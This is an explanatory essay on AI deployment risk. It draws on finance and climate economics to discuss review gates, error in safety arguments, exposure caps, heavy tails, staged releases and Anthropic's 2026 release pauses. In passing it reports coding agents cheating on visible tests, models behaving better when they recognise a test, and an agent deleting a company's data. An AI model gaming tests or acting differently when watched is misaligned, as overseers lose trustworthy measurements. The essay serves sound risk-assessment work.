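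The claim follows almost directly from the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this depends on how a system is built. If review blocks a share $q$ of these actions in time, the irreversible part of the loss falls by the same share. Review would have to block more than 98% of them to cut the loss from $148,000 to $2,500. In their more realistic simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined and missed others when too many arrived at once. With review alone, about 660 irreversible losses remained per million sessions.

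It therefore matters most whether a check happens before an action takes effect, and how often the check works. A bank that holds every payment for two days has time to detect a bad one and prevent the loss. Prevention also has to be nearly complete. The cheapest acceptable design in the example made 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, and a forgotten access token like the one at PocketOS could undo that.

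### Where the comparison breaks down

In some ways an AI developer has an easier job than a bank, because it can repeat its experiments. Nobody can rerun August 2007, but a developer can give a model the same request a million times, change one sentence and start again. Vaid used this approach to show that telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Economists rarely get such clean evidence about the causes of a crisis. However, repeating tests gives a developer information only about the inputs it already has.

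A company also has more control over its agent than a bank has over a market. A bank that tries to sell once its losses reach a limit may find no buyers, as UBS did with its mortgage securities. A company can use software to block an agent's payment before any money leaves the account.

AI models change quickly, as do a bank's trading positions. Historical simulation handles this by applying old data to the new positions, and OpenAI's simulated deployments similarly apply old data to the new model. But a new model can itself make the old data less relevant, because people start asking it to do things its predecessor couldn't do. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend repeating the validation whenever the underlying model changes.

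A model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem said to have no equivalent in banking. Traders who choose positions that value-at-risk (VaR) models miss come close, since they also make the measured risk lower than the real risk. But inspecting a bond doesn't change its price, whereas a test that a model recognises can change the behaviour being measured.

The largest difference from finance may be that attackers search for an AI system's worst failures. An attack on a model can become more likely as more agents use it, because the attacker gains more from the same work, whereas a recession doesn't become more likely because a bank has made more loans. Past attack rates are then a poor guide to future ones, even if the model hasn't changed. Attackers also look for attacks that take little effort, which may not be the ones a security team expects. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's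 simulations, moderately worsening every factor at once pushed each kind of harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its limit. A team that tests only one extreme attack at a time could miss this.

UBS could eventually put a figure on its losses, whereas some harms from AI systems have no price. Banks also have records of many crises, but a company may have seen only one severe common shock that affected all its agents, or none. Nagaraj and Lee consider the probability of such a shock the most important number in their framework and the hardest to estimate. They recommend assuming a pessimistic value, then varying it to see how much the conclusions change.

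## How should a deployment decision use estimates and bounds together?

Suppose the payments company has an argument, drawn from tests and a fitted tail, that its agent misdirects one payment in a billion tasks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of failure if the argument behind it is sound. If $e$ is the chance that the argument is mistaken, the probability of a failure $F$ is

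$$P(F) = (1-e)\,P(F \mid \text{sound argument}) + e\,P(F \mid \text{mistaken argument})$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that in this case the agent really fails once in 10,000 tasks:

$$P(F) = 0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The total risk is a thousand times the original estimate, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve it.

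A 1% chance of a mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also discuss a particle collider safety analysis that put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The corrected risk was even lower, so a flaw in a safety analysis doesn't always mean that the risk was understated.

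One objection is that a mistake could equally mean the true probability is lower than the estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance they are wrong, an estimate they would raise from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$ should still rise to about $10^{-7}$.

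The weakest part of the calculation is the probability of failure if the argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. Changing it in the example from one in 10,000 to one in ten million would lower the total to two in a billion. The company could base this number on evidence such as the failure rates of earlier versions of the agent, rather than on intuition.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about $10^{-8}$. But two analyses that rely on the same detector can both be wrong for the same reason.

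The average of $10^{-6}$ also poorly describes what would happen. At ten million tasks a day, it means ten failures a day, but the agent would have either one failure in 100 days or 1,000 failures a day. The company could almost certainly tell which from the first day's payments, provided it can recognise a wrong payment, so it has a good reason to limit what it can lose on that day.

### Events outside the model

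In *Amaranth and the limits of mathematical modelling*, the economist John Kay similarly distinguishes the risk that a model describes from "off-model" risk, the risk that the model itself fails. When Switzerland stopped fixing the franc's exchange rate to the euro in January 2015, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer called the result a 20-standard-deviation event. Kay (2015), in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, reports that some banks had estimated the franc's volatility from years when the rate was fixed. He compares betting that a fixed rate will hold to tailgating, which saves a little time on every trip until the crash. If a fixed rate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending on any given day, it has a 63% chance of ending within 1,000 days.

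Kay argues that extreme outcomes come much more often from events a model leaves out than from very unlikely events within it, and that most risk models therefore can't protect financial institutions from catastrophe. This is too strong as a general claim, because all his examples are failures and the Dutch flood forecasts have held up fairly well. But the deletion of PocketOS's data fits his description. An estimate of how often the coding agent mishandled web domains would have been useless, because nobody at the company knew that the token could delete data.

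The payments agent's daily cap, by contrast, applies even to wrong payments caused by an attack nobody has invented yet.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose the payments company is deciding whether to deploy its agent for a day, with or without the $100,000 cap. The agent saves $20,000 a day, or $18,000 with the cap, because the cap delays some legitimate payments. If the estimate of one failure in a billion tasks is right, the average loss is about $5 a day. If the agent instead fails once in 10,000 tasks, it misdirects 1,000 payments of $500 each.

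| | Don't deploy | Deploy with cap | Deploy without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | $0 | $18,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss if the estimate is wrong | $0 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Average net gain, 1% chance that it is wrong | $0 | $17,000 | $15,000 |
| Average net gain, 0.1% chance that it is wrong | $0 | $17,900 | $19,500 |
| Largest possible loss | $0 | $100,000 | $20 million |

If the company minimises its expected loss, counting missed savings as a loss, it should use the cap when the estimate has a 1% chance of being wrong, but not when the chance is 0.1%. The choice switches at 0.5%, and the company cannot measure the chance of a mistake that precisely. The rule also assumes that all outcomes can be measured on a common scale and that the company can survive the bad ones. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* describes similar difficulties in climate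 policy, where no single set of probabilities is credible and people disagree about what policy should achieve.

If the company instead minimises the worst possible loss, it needs no probabilities, and based on the table it would not deploy, however much the agent would save. But this assumes that not deploying is safe. If employees currently make the payments and one of them could send $20 million to a fraudster, not deploying has the same worst case as deploying without a cap, and the company would now choose to deploy with a cap.

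The third approach is to set a limit on exposure and then choose the best option within it. If the company can afford to lose at most $100,000 in a day, it rules out deploying without a cap and picks the remaining option with the highest average gain, which is deploying with a cap. The choice is the same whether the chance of a mistake is 1% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, the cap lowers the company's average gain by $1,600 a day, which is effectively an insurance premium. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* describes a climate-policy model scenario that takes the same approach, balancing costs and benefits as usual but keeping warming below a precautionary limit such as 2 °C.

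The third approach seems best for most deployments, because less of the decision depends on the least reliable number. But someone still has to decide how much the company can afford to lose, preferably before anyone calculates how profitable a higher limit would be.

### What heavy tails do to expected loss

Expected loss can also depend on outcomes so extreme that there are no data on them. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the model makes this dependence more likely. For example, if an analyst knows that outcomes follow a normal distribution but has to estimate its variance from data, the forecast follows Student's t-distribution, which has a heavier tail. More data would thin the tail, but data on extreme events are scarce.

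His *dismal theorem* combines this heavier tail with the idea that losses hurt more as people become poorer. Under certain assumptions, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected harm is infinite. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let $c$ be consumption, $\alpha > 1$ the degree of risk aversion and $k$ a number that is smaller when the tail is heavier. Near zero consumption, probability times harm is proportional to

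$$c^{\,k+1-\alpha}$$

and the total is finite only if $\alpha < k+2$. With $\alpha=2.5$ and $k=1.5$ it is finite, and with $\alpha=3.5$ and $k=1$ it is infinite. A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough for an infinite expected harm.

Nordhaus objects that, on these assumptions, society should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of its hitting the Earth. A finite upper limit on the uncertain quantity also removes the infinity, and he argues that ice-core data provide one for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Finally, the theorem doesn't include a choice between policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their contribution to expected harm would be irrelevant to any decision.

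In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) replied that infinity is a "side show" and that the real problem is how much the answer depends on assumptions about the tail. He fitted two distributions to the same estimates of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled, a 50% chance of at least 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C. The chance of at least 10 °C was 1.4% with a power-law tail and less than one in a million with a normal distribution. Choosing an upper limit doesn't solve this problem, because the expected harm then depends on the limit. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of the later research, Conte and Kelly (2021) add that limited data make it hard to establish how heavy the relevant tail is.

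The payments company's own figures show why both sides are partly right. The table gives the average loss per failure under different limits on a single loss, assuming that losses from single failures follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale of $500.

| Shape $\xi$ | Limit of $100,000 | Limit of $20 million | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $990 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $2,650 | $5,300 | infinite |
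| 1.5 | $5,700 | $38,100 | infinite |

Raising the limit from $100,000 to $20 million hardly changes the average loss if the shape is 0.5, but makes it almost seven times as large if the shape is 1.5. The company may not know which shape is right, but this matters less with the lower limit, where the three averages differ by a factor of less than six, compared with 38 for the higher limit. An enforced exposure bound therefore reduces the expected loss and makes the estimate of it more reliable.

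A company can set its own upper limit and have the bank enforce it, whereas climate economists' upper limit is an assumption about nature that may be wrong.

### What a limit can't decide

A company that ignores probabilities can't tell which harm to limit first. Suppose one control prevents a payment fraud and another prevents a data leak. Either harm would cost $1 million, and each control costs $500 a day. If the fraud would otherwise happen on one day in 10,000 and the leak on one day in 100, the first control saves an average of $100 a day and the second saves $10,000. The company should limit access to the data first. The fraud control is worth its cost only if the company couldn't survive the loss.

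The estimates needn't be precise for this, because one probability would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 relative to the other to reverse the order. Rough estimates can come from expert judgment or from similar systems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing risks to the public, argues that there is no alternative to such rough evidence when a decision is unavoidable, since doing nothing is also a choice.

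Without estimates, a company also can't answer someone who describes an enormous but absurdly unlikely disaster and demands that it shut the agent down, a problem known as *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is reasonable in a debate about AI as a whole, but it doesn't help a company decide which of the many imaginable failures of a payments agent deserve a limit.

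### Releasing in stages

A developer can learn as it goes only if it can reverse course. Weitzman argues that waiting to see how bad climate change gets would be sensible if carbon dioxide left the atmosphere quickly, but about 70% of the increase would remain a century after all emissions stopped. A company can withdraw a faulty payments agent within minutes, so it can learn from use if the losses before withdrawal are small enough.

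A staged release uses both a bound and an estimate. Limiting the number of users at each stage bounds the exposure, and the results of each stage provide an estimate for the next. Suppose the payments company releases a new version to 10, then 100, then all 1,000 of its customers, with each stage lasting a week. Each customer gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day and has a cap of $100,000 a day. The table assumes that no failures occur at any stage.

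| Customers | Tasks in the week | 95% upper bound on $p$ afterwards | Failures the bound allows in the following week | Largest loss a day during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 | 30 | $1 million |
| 100 | 7 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 30 | $10 million |
| 1,000 | 70 million | 1 in 23 million | 3 | $100 million |

By the rule of three, if $n$ tasks produce no failures, the upper bound on $p$ is about $3/n$. A stage ten times as large could therefore have up to 30 failures on average, however large the previous stage was. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that the larger stage also has no failures is only 1 in 11.

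Whether a tenfold expansion is acceptable therefore depends on what each failure can cost. If the next stage is $k$ times as large and no failure can cost more than $s$, the bound on the expected loss is

$$\frac{3}{n} \times kn \times s = 3ks$$

If payments are limited to $500, a tenfold expansion could bring an expected loss of up to $15,000 for the week. If the company accepts an expected loss of $100,000, it could expand 66-fold. With a limit of $50,000 per payment, it would have to make the next stage smaller than the last to keep the expected loss within $100,000. If one failure would be a catastrophe, keeping the expected number of failures below one requires the next stage to be less than a third as large as the previous one, so a clean record can never justify expanding.

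The first stage also protects against a badly wrong estimate. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, the first 700,000 tasks would produce about 70 wrong payments, costing $35,000. The company would almost certainly see a failure in that stage and could stop before the other 990 customers were affected.

All this assumes that the next stage's customers resemble the previous ones. Companies often start with their most careful customers, and fraudsters may ignore an agent until it has many users. Choosing the first customers at random would help with the first problem but not the second. A week is also too short if suppliers take a month to complain about missing payments.

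### Numerical thresholds and risk models

A company or regulator can also set a maximum acceptable probability of failure. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, insurers must develop models that show a probability of imminent collapse below 0.5%. Kay objects that insurers fail for reasons outside these models, such as fraud or the long-hidden danger of asbestos.

A developer that set a numerical threshold for releasing an AI model would face the same objection. A stricter threshold also depends more on the argument behind the estimate. Suppose again that the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the true probability would be 10%. Accounting for this raises an estimate of 0.5% only to about 0.6%, but it raises an estimate of one in a million to about one in a thousand. A developer could require a second, independent argument for very low estimates, or combine a looser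 threshold with a limit on exposure.

Quantitative risk models have to make up for a lack of data on losses from AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing distributions from similar systems, such as conventional warehouse robots, and updating them as data on AI arrive. In one version, the AI system performs as the conventional system ordinarily does with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and has a heavy-tailed failure with probability $\varepsilon$. Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them.

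Experts would have to choose $\varepsilon$ and the shape of the tail, and the result depends heavily on their choices. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and the failures follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a scale of $10,000, the failures add $20 to the average loss per task if the shape parameter is 0.5 and $100 if it is 0.9. Such a model is more useful for comparing a workflow with and without AI, and for finding which assumptions matter, than for certifying that a risk is below a threshold.

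Insurance also combines an estimate with a bound. The premium depends on how much the insurer expects to pay, and the coverage limit is the most it will pay. An exclusion sets that limit to zero for one kind of loss. The customer bears any loss the policy doesn't cover, so a company with a $1 million policy and an AI agent that can lose $5 million could have to pay up to $4 million itself.

### Anthropic's pauses

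On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. A passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the classifiers as "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks more capable models need. The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

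These restrictions limit exposure, but deciding whether to lift them requires an estimate of how much misuse the classifiers miss. Relying on an estimate makes sense for harms such as help with weapons, where capping the number of harmful answers offers little protection. It also makes the quality of the tests especially important, since an error in them would affect every user at once.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change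 the probability. Comparing deploying now with never deploying would leave out the option of waiting until the system is safer.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. If a problem appears about once in 100 days of use, it has a 13% chance of appearing within 14 days and a 45% to 59% chance of appearing within 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait would catch common problems but miss most of the rarer ones.

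Johnson reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. This resembles a recommendation by Ord and colleagues that one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real. Outside evaluators can reduce the chance that a mistake in the developer's argument goes unnoticed, especially if they use their own tests and detectors.
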